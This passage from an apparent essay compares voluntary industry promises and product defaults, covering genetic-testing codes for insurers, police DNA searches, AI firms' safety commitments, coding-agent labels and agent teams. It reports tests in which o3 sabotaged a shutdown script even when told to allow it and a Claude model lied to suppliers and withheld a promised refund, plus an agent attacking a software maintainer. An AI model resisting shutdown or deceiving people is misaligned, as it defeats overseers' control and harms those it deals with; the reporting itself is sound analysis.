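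The threat of a statute gives an industry as a whole more reason to keep a promise than it gives any one company. Suppose ten insurers have promised to ignore genetic tests, and a statute would cost each of them £5 million. One insurer can earn an extra £1 million by using the tests anyway, but doing so raises the chance of a statute by ten percentage points. Its own expected loss is £500,000, so it still gains, while the expected loss across all ten is £5 million. A trade association can make cheating less profitable by expelling members who do it. But if companies stop expecting a statute, they have little reason to keep any promise that costs them much.

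### What a promise costs an insurer

A life insurer usually sets its price once, at the start of a policy that may run for 50 years. Its main worry about genetic tests is anti-selection, in which people who have learned that they are at high risk buy more insurance at the ordinary price. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 carries a gene variant that makes a claim five times as likely. If carriers find out and become four times as likely to apply, the average cost per customer goes from

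(999 + 5) / 1,000 = 1.004 to (999 + 4 × 5) / 1,003 ≈ 1.016,

a rise of about 1.2%. If ten applicants in 1,000 carry such a variant, the same behaviour raises the cost by about 11%. Ignoring test results is therefore cheap while few people have them, and gets more expensive as testing spreads. Insurers can reduce the cost by keeping the right to ask about very large policies.

Patients have the opposite worry. If insurers can use the results, some people will avoid a test that might have saved their lives. Four countries have dealt with this conflict in different ways:

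| Country | Rule for life insurers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Agreement with the government since 2001; insurers may ask only about Huntington's disease, and only above £500,000 | The insurers' trade association |
| Australia | Industry moratorium from 2019 for policies up to A$500,000; statutory ban since 8 October 2026 | First the industry, now the financial regulator |
| Canada | Statutory ban since 2017 | Criminal courts |
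| United States | No federal ban; the act of 2008 covers health insurers and employers | Some states have their own laws |

### Britain and Australia

Britain's insurers made their promise under pressure. In May 2001 the Human Genetics Commission, which advised the government, recommended a temporary ban enforced by law. That autumn the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) announced a five-year moratorium instead. They kept renewing it. The current code, dated October 2018, is the sixth version and has no expiry date, according to the ABI's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*.

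The code covers predictive tests, which look for a future disease in somebody without symptoms. The UK government's three-yearly review, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), found that 93% of new life policies in 2024 were below the £500,000 limit. Even above the limit, an insurer can ask only about tests for Huntington's, not *BRCA1* or anything else. Insurers may apply to the government to add other diseases, but they have not done so in over 20 years.

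Customers made only five complaints in 2024. The UK government takes this as a sign that the code works, but insurers collect the figures themselves, and an applicant they turn down may never learn that a test result was the reason. Applicants disclosed 2,700 predictive test results that year. Insurers may use a favourable result to offset a bad family history, but they are supposed to ignore nearly all the others.

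Australia's insurers promised less than Britain's. *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* recounts that a parliamentary committee recommended a ban like Britain's in 2018, but the government did not respond. The insurers' association introduced its own moratorium in July 2019, at first for five years. The limit for life cover was little more than half the British one, and above it insurers could use any genetic result. Anyone who exceeded the limit for one type of cover, such as income protection, also lost the moratorium's protection for the other types in the same application.

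The government did pay for a study of the moratorium, A-GLIMMER, which Monash University led from 2020 to 2023. One paper from the study, *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 367 people who had taken or been eligible for a genetic test. Of those who answered each question, 84% had never heard of the moratorium and 88% wanted legislation. Fifty-three people reported difficulty getting insurance because of their results, and 12 of them said it had happened after the moratorium began. One of the 12 was a 43-year-old woman with a harmful *BRCA2* variant. An insurer refused her life cover without explanation, although she had had her ovaries removed and went for regular scans.

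The survey can't show how many of the 12 cases broke the moratorium, because insurers could still use results above the limits. The researchers also recruited partly through patient groups, whose members may worry about insurance more than most people. But doctors and counsellors saw the same fear. In the *A-GLIMMER Interim Stakeholder Report* (2022), 39% of 154 health professionals said patients were still delaying tests because of life insurance, and 18% said patients were declining them.

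Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination* reports that some insurers asked applicants about genetic tests when the moratorium forbade it, and that applicants had no effective way to seek redress. The A-GLIMMER Project's *Final Stakeholder Report of the Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* recommends a statutory ban.

On 1 April 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law banning life insurers from using adverse genetic test results. An insurer who seeks or uses protected genetic information commits a strict-liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove intent (Regulation Tomorrow, *Protecting genetic information is no joke*, 2026). Penalties run up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). Applicants can still volunteer a favourable result in writing, and insurers can still ask about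 diseases that a doctor has diagnosed (Australian Treasury, *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results*, 2026).

LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* quotes a lawyer who says the insurers' new association, the Council of Australian Life Insurers, publicly supported the ban. A law that binds every insurer can suit companies that were already keeping the promise, because they no longer have to fear that a competitor will quietly use the tests.

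### Canada and the United States

Canada's insurers made their offer too late to prevent a statute. In January 2017, with a bill already before the House of Commons, they said they would ignore genetic test results for life policies up to C$250,000. Parliament passed the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act that spring, against the cabinet's wishes. The act made it a crime to demand a genetic test or its result as a condition of a contract. Offenders face a fine of up to C$1 million, up to five years in prison, or both. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 2020 by five votes to four.

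The US Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008. It stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A healthy woman with the Huntington's gene can therefore get health insurance on ordinary terms, but a long-term care insurer may refuse to cover the nursing care she will probably need. American insurers never filled this gap with a national promise like Britain's. Some states have acted, and in 2020 Florida barred all three kinds of insurer from using genetic test results.

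### Why the British promise lasted

The British agreement lasted partly because it cost insurers little. British centres carried out only about 450 predictive tests for Huntington's a year between 1993 and 2014, according to Baig and colleagues, and other predictive tests were also uncommon for much of the time the agreement was in force. But Australia's insurers gave up even less, and their moratorium lasted only seven years.

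The British government's part in the agreement probably matters more. An insurer that wants to use another test must apply to the government, which must have at least four experts review the request. Australia's insurers wrote their own terms and could have changed them, so doctors could not confidently tell patients how insurers would treat a result in ten years. The ABI also makes compliance a condition of membership, which gives each of its more than 300 member firms a reason to comply.

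The British promise may become harder to keep. The government wants genomics to be part of everyone's care, and anti-selection gets worse for insurers as more people learn their risks. The code depends on a distinction between predictive and diagnostic tests that doctors find hard to apply. In a government consultation with 57 responses, over 70% of respondents said there were some tests they could not confidently classify. AI software can also increasingly predict disease from ordinary health records, which the code doesn't cover because it applies only to genetic tests.

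### Police searches of DNA databases

In April 2018 police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, who later pleaded guilty to 13 murders from the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had made a DNA profile from old evidence and uploaded it to sites including GEDmatch, a free service where people looked for relatives by comparing data from companies such as 23andMe. They found distant cousins of the killer, and genealogists built family trees that led to DeAngelo, who had never uploaded anything himself.

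The same method can expose innocent people who never joined a database. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that a search of about 1.3 million profiles would find a third cousin or closer for 60% of Americans of European descent. A website's promise to its users therefore also affects relatives who have no account and no say in what is promised.

After the arrest, GEDmatch told its users that police could search the site, but only to solve murders and sexual assaults or to identify remains. Within months, its co-founder Curtis Rogers made an exception for a case in which someone had choked a 71-year-old woman in a Utah church. The police feared another attack, and the search led them to a 17-year-old. Rogers's decision was understandable, but he heard only from the police, and the users whose data they searched had no chance to object.

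When the exception became public in May 2019, users and genealogists protested. GEDmatch widened the list of crimes but excluded every profile from police searches unless its owner opted in. By November, about 185,000 of 1.3 million users (14%) had opted in. The new setting didn't fully protect the rest, because that year a Florida judge approved a warrant to search the whole database, and GEDmatch complied within a day.

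A wider industry promise worked little better. In 2018 several testing companies backed privacy guidelines from the Future of Privacy Forum that called for companies to require legal process before giving genetic data to the police. One of them, FamilyTreeDNA, turned out to be letting the FBI search for matches. The forum removed the company from its list of supporters, the only sanction it had.

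An interim US Justice Department policy took effect in November 2019. Investigators may generally search only in cases of violent crime or unidentified remains, must try the government's own DNA database first, and may use only services that warn their customers about police searches. The policy binds the department's own agencies, and other police forces when the department pays for the work, but a local force using its own money could ignore it. Maryland and Montana passed the first state laws in 2021, so companies there can no longer waive the rules for a detective with a sympathetic case. Maryland requires a judge's approval and limits searches to serious crimes, while Montana requires a warrant.

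### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. As with the insurers, the companies made promises in place of a law, but nobody was given the job of checking that they kept them.

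*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions answered from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

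These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models.

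The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's technical reports may have helped its members, but those companies also had the most staff and public attention. The White House had no equivalent of the ABI's rule that a firm must comply to remain a member. The threat of regulation also receded when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, though the voluntary commitments remained in place.

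### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic alone made a more demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed the company to pause development if a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

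Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but this was not enough to prove them dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

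Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a company executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Insurers have a similar problem with genetic tests. If one insurer ignored the tests while its competitors used them, the people at highest risk would all apply to that insurer.

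Anthropic still says it would delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. This is a conditional preference like those in Bicchieri's account of norms. But neither condition holds when several companies are close in capability and at least one of them is careless, which is when a pause is most needed and would set a company back the most.

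Many critics called the change a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing. One critic, responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

In Anthropic's defence, the policy had contained an escape clause from the start. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version it let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic still let people believe that the commitment was binding. They disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also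 point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. However, the company mostly judges its own progress, and they argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

That last argument is hard to answer. Anthropic's reasoning implies that only a rule for everyone can secure a pause. Australia's experience with insurers also suggests that promises outsiders can't enforce are no substitute for such a rule. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same main sections.

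### Promises about agents

Few of these commitments deal with how an agent treats strangers. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. The 2026 policy covers agents, but mainly those working inside the company. Anthropic's risk reports must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company also aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, but it calls this a public goal, not a hard commitment.

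Outsiders can at least check whether a risk report appears on time. But the policy is about catastrophes, so it doesn't help a volunteer programmer who has forty unwanted code changes to review. Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and some promise that their bots will obey robots.txt. Companies can withdraw these promises as easily as GEDmatch made its exception, and OpenAI has already withdrawn its robots.txt promise for ChatGPT-User.

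A promise on the British model would be harder to withdraw. The companies behind the main agents could agree with a government that their agents will always identify themselves and stay away from sites that refuse them by name. Any exception would need the government's approval. This would burden the companies far less than pausing development, and site owners could catch many breaches in their own logs. The agreement would not bind individuals who run their own agents, such as MJ Rathbun, because those individuals belong to no association that could expel them.

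## Defaults set by the makers of phones and AI agents

Most people who run their own agents use models trained by a developer, and that training determines much of how the agents behave. A maker who builds a norm into a product can get people to follow it without their ever deciding to.

A default is what a product does unless its user changes the setting. Makers can also influence behavior less strongly, by adding a polite option that is easy to switch on, or more strongly, by locking a setting so that nobody can switch it off. Phone companies in Japan added an easy polite option for ringtones and locked a setting on cameras.

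### Silent mode

People who wanted an early mobile phone to stay quiet had to turn it off and miss calls. Vibration let the phone alert only its owner. Japanese companies named the setting "manner mode", and on many phones the owner could switch it on by holding down a single key. The iPhone, released in 2007, had a silence switch on its side that people could find by touch. The gain from leaving the ringer on, *g* in the condition *p* × *s* > *g*, had mostly been the chance to notice a call. With vibration, *g* was close to zero, so even a weak sanction was enough to outweigh it.

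*A Media Genealogy of the Japanese Mobile Phone, 1997–2007* (St. Louis, 2023) traces how the phone went from an office tool for professionals to something that Japanese people of all ages used every day. All these new users got manner mode, a button that silences the phone, with the phone itself, whereas many of AOL's subscribers never found the FAQ. The button's separate effect is hard to judge, because railways were also asking passengers to use it and the carrier NTT DoCoMo was still advertising good manners in December 2005. But the railways' request depended on phones having a silent mode.

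Ringing was still the default, so people had to remember to change it. Even those who remembered could get it wrong. In January 2012, Alan Gilbert stopped the New York Philharmonic near the end of Mahler's Ninth Symphony because an iPhone in the front row kept ringing. The audience shouted at its owner, who later told the *New York Times* that he had received the phone the day before and had silenced it, but did not know that the alarm would sound anyway. Apple had designed the alarm to do this, reasonably assuming that people who silence a phone at night still want it to wake them.

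### The camera shutter

In November 2000, the Japanese carrier J-Phone began selling Sharp's J-SH04, which made camera phones popular in Japan. People soon worried about covert photographs, especially ones taken up women's skirts on trains and escalators. No law required it, but Japanese carriers had manufacturers add a shutter sound that owners could not turn off, even in silent mode. In 2004, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry body, adopted a standard that called for a similar sound, at 60 to 68 decibels. The standard has no legal force, but Samsung and Apple followed it.

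The shutter sound had to be locked on because the people most eager to turn it off were the ones it was meant to catch. The carriers also had to act together, because a carrier that added the sound alone would have annoyed its own customers to protect the strangers they photographed.

The sound raises *p*, the chance of detection, but only if somebody hears it. Sixty decibels is about as loud as a conversation, and a train can be louder. Owners can also install a silent camera app or buy a phone abroad. Neither country ran anything like a controlled test. In South Korea, police recorded about 2,400 covert filming offences in 2012 and about 6,400 in 2017. The rise doesn't show that the sound failed, because many offenders used hidden cameras instead of phones, more victims may have come forward, and the total might have been higher without the sound.

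The shutter sound mostly bothered people with nothing to hide, such as parents photographing a sleeping baby. In 2023 South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission surveyed 3,851 people, and about 85% wanted users to be able to turn the sound off. Most of them presumably still disapproved of covert photography but objected to a method that treated every owner as a suspect and that a determined offender could easily avoid.

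### How far one developer's choice reaches

A new default spreads slowly when people have to buy a new phone to get it. If a fifth of owners replace their phones each year, a setting that appears only on new phones reaches about 49% of owners (1 − 0.8³) after three years. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the behaviour of every copy in a day. The copies then act alike in situations where people would have differed, so a developer that supplies 30% of the agents on a forum can change how all of those agents behave with one decision. That share is larger than the committed minority of 25% that was enough to change a convention in the naming experiments on people.

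Mistakes spread just as far. A model that holds ten million conversations a day and misleads a stranger in one of every thousand misleads 10,000 people daily.

But the developer doesn't fully control how an agent behaves. Businesses that build products on a model add their own instructions, and users add more. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer, later published the file that set its personality, which included an instruction not to back down when it was right. A few lines from one user thus worked against any restraint the developer had trained into the model.

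### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

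The three companies largely agree that a model should let people stop it. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model therefore could not justify breaking a rule by saying it had finished the task. Anthropic lets Claude object to a shutdown but not resist one by lying or sabotage. OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

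They differ more on honesty. Anthropic tells Claude to "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", which covers strangers as well as customers. If Claude negotiates for a buyer, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the seller but not represent the seller's interests. OpenAI's main honesty rule concerns the user. In the version OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the rule was a default that businesses building on the model could override within OpenAI's usage policies.

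On disclosure, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This duty is weaker than the one in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, because someone who mistakes an AI's email for a human's has no reason to ask. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft's draft forbids models from hiding their reasoning. That helps the people who supervise a model, but it does not tell a volunteer programmer whether a person or an AI sent a code change.

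The companies probably agree most about making agents easy to stop because their customers want that. A business that buys an agent needs to be able to switch it off, but may gain nothing when the agent is frank with strangers. Those strangers don't pay for the agent, just as the people being photographed don't pay for the phone that makes a shutter sound.

### What models do in tests

A published rule only states what the developer wants. OpenAI released early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec when it published the 2025 version, but a company's test of its own models against its own rules is limited evidence.

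Outside researchers have found breaches. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The instruction made sabotage much rarer, but not rare enough for the shutdown to be reliable.

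Models can also become less honest with third parties under pressure. In February 2026 Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and did not pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Anthropic had published its constitution only weeks before. Nobody lost any money, and the model may have recognised that the business was a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real customers. Both companies have since released newer models, which these results don't cover.

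### Agents that sign their work

Some coding agents label what they write. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit message. When GitHub's Copilot agent works on a task by itself, it appears as the author of the commit, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Users don't have to remember to disclose the agent's involvement, and reviewers can search for the label.

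Labels also let researchers count the work AI agents do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing about 4% of public commits on GitHub. Such counts generally rely on the label, so they miss commits from anyone who has removed it.

Claude Code's users can easily turn the label off in the settings, which helps projects that don't want it, such as Requests and RustPython. But contributors who expect maintainers to reject AI-written code can turn it off too. The label therefore appears mostly on commits by people who don't mind disclosing their use of AI or never thought about it. That may be a large group, and it is useful to know about their work, but a maintainer can't assume that a human wrote an unlabelled commit.

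Agent developers could make the label impossible to turn off, as carriers did with the shutter sound. Users who wanted to hide an agent's involvement would then copy the code into their own commits, much as covert photographers installed silent camera apps.

### Agents that correct each other on Moltbook

Developers don't write rules for every situation, so agents that deal with one another might also develop norms of their own. In laboratory experiments, groups of language models have formed conventions, but the models had no way to express disapproval of one another. Researchers can look for disapproval on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People can read the site, but only agents are supposed to post.

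Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They found that 7,173 posts (18.4%) contained words that tell a reader to do something, such as "run", "must" or "how to". They also sorted the comments by keyword, counting a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a warning such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Warnings made up a larger share of the replies to posts with instructions than of the replies to other posts. Insults were rare in both groups. Among all the comments that could be classified by keyword, however, endorsements outnumbered warnings.

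The keywords identified instructions by wording alone, so a post that recommends a harmless program counts the same as one that tells agents to hand over passwords. Posts with instructions may also attract more warnings simply because readers can't easily reply "don't do this" to a post without any, such as a poem.

A second paper on the same data, *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (Manik and Wang, 2026), found that each increase of one standard deviation in a post's instructional wording multiplied the odds of a corrective reply by 1.136. For example, if 5% of replies were corrective, such an increase would raise the share to about 5.6%.

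The effect on the corrected agents is less clear. In 32 discussions, comments tended to contain fewer instructions after the first correction. But Manik and Wang had picked discussions that already contained instructions, so some decline was likely anyway. They found no statistically significant change in individual agents' next 5, 10 or 20 contributions.

Both *p* and *s* look small in the condition *p* × *s* > *g*. For *p*, at least 85% of the archived posts had no reply, though the archive consists of periodic snapshots and may be incomplete. For *s*, a correction is a weak sanction if it doesn't change what the agent does next.

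It is also uncertain how many of these agents acted on their own. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as one. A study by Riegler and Gautam, who built the archive that Manik and Wang used, found coordinated bot networks and attempts at manipulation on the site (cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026). Manik and Wang treat everything in the archive as the work of autonomous agents, but some of the warnings may have come from agents whose owners had told them to give warnings.

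### Good coordination, bad conduct

Agents in a shared space can organise themselves without permission. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) draws on published accounts of two incidents that year in which agents adopted common ways of working together. The accounts do not establish that agents punished others for ignoring these practices, so the practices were closer to conventions than to social norms.

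Simon's more important point is that a group can coordinate well while doing something nobody authorised. Like the whalers in Ellickson's study, agents that follow their group's conventions may cooperate well with one another and still do harm outside the group.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

If agents do little to restrain one another, whoever sets up a team can assign one agent to restrain the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

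One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, that gives an average of

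(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With two older models, the gap was one to five points.

The researchers looked for diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. The coders mostly kept to their assigned pieces, which is usually what a manager wants, but it left nobody responsible for the result.

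Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. This table shows the average change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, and how much of it went away once they accounted for testing, noticing and fixing:

| Arrangement | Change (percentage points) | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
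| Team with a safety lead | +26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders and was allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification hardly affected whether agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious about their own part.

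Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The safety lead was in the position of a conductor on a noisy train, who can't leave the problem to others as one of 20 passengers can. General instructions to look out for problems are closer to a social norm, and here they were not enough.

The results on other tasks were similar but less consistent. In one task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Having both a lead and a specification nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. In another task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help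 with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above a single agent's, and adding a specification raised them further.

The study covered only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It also takes the single agent's choice as the standard, although that choice can be wrong too. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its labels, despite instructions to rely only on quotations. Still, appointing a lead is easy enough that a business could try it on its own agents without waiting for more research.

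### Is a company's rule a norm?

One could object that these defaults have little to do with norms. On Bicchieri's definition, people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and think they should follow it too. But a phone clicks because its manufacturer made it click, and Claude says it is an AI because Anthropic trained it to. These are product decisions, which a company can reverse if the product stops selling.

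Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) support part of this in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They argue that when agents have little autonomy, patterns in their behaviour should be attributed to their operators. Trading programs on a stock exchange, for example, form a society of firms rather than programs. They also think no real society of AI agents exists yet. On this view, an agent that identifies itself is following its developer's policy, and any norm would be found among the developers.

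Japanese carriers all adopted the shutter sound on camera phones without a law, and each could see that the others had done so. AI developers also read one another's rules, and a company that let its agents pose as humans would attract criticism partly because its competitors forbid it. But developers do not always adopt the same rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a page that a user asked for.

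A default can also create a norm among users. If agents identify themselves for several years, people will come to expect it and may object to an agent that doesn't. But this may not happen. After almost 20 years of the shutter sound, most South Koreans in the survey still wanted the right to turn it off. Manner mode was more successful, probably because people already disliked ringing phones and the button made it easy to silence them. Having agents identify themselves may also fit what users want, since many people already want to know when they are dealing with a machine.

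The objection is strongest if the company doesn't commit to keep publishing its full rules. A critic in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, points out that publishing today's rules then means little, because the company could later adopt secret ones without breaking any promise. The critic also wants companies to publish the rules for models that they use only internally. Outsiders can't test whether those models admit to being AIs the way they can with public agents.

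## How norms become statutes, or do not

Developers can change their models' rules whenever they like. A statute would take that freedom away, but legislatures do not always turn a good norm into law. A statute can permit what the norm forbade, replace a norm that people were ignoring, or repeat one that already worked. Lawmakers occasionally adopt the norm itself as law.

### A statute that overrode the norm

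By 2001 many experienced internet users thought that businesses should send email advertising only to people who had asked for it. Gavin, Eastlake and Hambridge (2001) put this custom in writing in *How to Advertise Responsibly Using E-Mail and Newsgroups*. They argued that an extra message costs the sender almost nothing, while recipients and their providers bear costs they never agreed to. They recommended "opt-in" lists, which people join themselves, and told advertisers in capital letters never to buy a mailing list. Like Hambridge's earlier guide, RFC 1855, the document was not binding.

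California turned the custom into law in September 2003. Its statute barred advertisers from emailing Californians unless they had opted in or already did business with the advertiser. Recipients could sue, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (2003). Since an email address does not show where its owner lives, any company with a national mailing list would have had to take the law into account.

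California's spam law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. Marketers "aggressively lobbied" Congress to override it before then, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). President Bush signed the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* on 16 December, and it took effect the day California's law would have.

Under CAN-SPAM, a business may email anyone until that person tells it to stop. Each message must have an honest subject line and sender, identify itself as an advertisement, and give a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender must honor an opt-out request within ten business days. The Act displaced the commercial email laws that 38 states had by then, except for rules against falsity and deception. Congress reasoned, fairly, that an honest business could not tell which state's law applied to an email address, but a national opt-in rule would also have solved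 that problem.

The difference between opt-out and opt-in rules grows with the number of senders. If 5,000 companies each send someone one lawful message, and opting out takes ten seconds, that person spends almost 14 hours opting out, compared with no time under an opt-in rule. CAUCE, a coalition against unsolicited email, warned the Senate that the opt-out approach would "condemn consumers to lives with more unsolicited email, not less".

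CAUCE also wanted recipients to be able to sue, because it doubted that officials would bring enough cases. Congress gave that right only to federal agencies, state authorities and internet providers. The penalties were large. States could claim up to $250 per message, usually with a limit of $2 million in total. But many spammers hid their identities, so *p*, the chance of being caught, stayed low.

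Few senders met the Act's terms. Of 1,133 unsolicited advertisements that reached five email accounts in June 2004, only 14.3% had a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. In a smaller sample from autumn 2006, the share was 5.7%. (The first test is a little stricter than the Act, which forbids misleading subject lines but does not require descriptive ones.)

The consent norm survived anyway, because Congress left providers free to refuse any mail. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* tells bulk senders to make sure that recipients "explicitly opt into getting messages" and to keep reported spam below 0.1%. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that mail from senders who break Google's requirements may go to the spam folder or never arrive. A marketer can therefore obey the statute and still fail to reach any Gmail user. But the norm now depends on a few large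 providers, which can change it without asking anyone.

### A norm that failed on the road

A passenger who makes a loud call on a train can expect cold looks, but nobody is there to disapprove when a driver makes a call alone in a car, even though a driver's mistake can kill somebody.

In 2001 New York became the first state to ban drivers from talking on hand-held phones. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *New York Bans Hand-Held Cell Phones* (2001), lawmakers acted after a poll found that 85% of voters favoured the ban. Police gave only warnings in November, then fines of up to $100. Until March 2002, drivers could avoid the fine by showing that they had bought hands-free equipment.

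Researchers watched drivers in four New York communities and two in Connecticut, which had not yet banned hand-held phones while driving. *Drivers' use of hand-held cell phones* found that the share of New York drivers using one fell from 2.3% to 1.1% after the state's ban, with no significant fall in Connecticut. By March 2003 New York's share was back up to 2.1% (Insurance Journal, 2004). Publicity had faded and the police had run no special campaigns. *Longer term effects of New York State's law* concluded that lasting compliance appears to need both vigorous enforcement and publicity.

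The rebound makes the law look less effective than it probably was, because phone use was growing everywhere. If use would otherwise have doubled to 4.6%, a rate of 2.3% would mean the ban had halved it. *Long-term effects of handheld cell phone laws* allows for this by estimating what would have happened without a ban. In Washington, D.C., use was still 43% below that estimate almost five years after the ban began. New York and Connecticut kept less of their early gains. Work Truck reports that use at first fell by 47% in New York and 76% in Connecticut, but then began to rise again.

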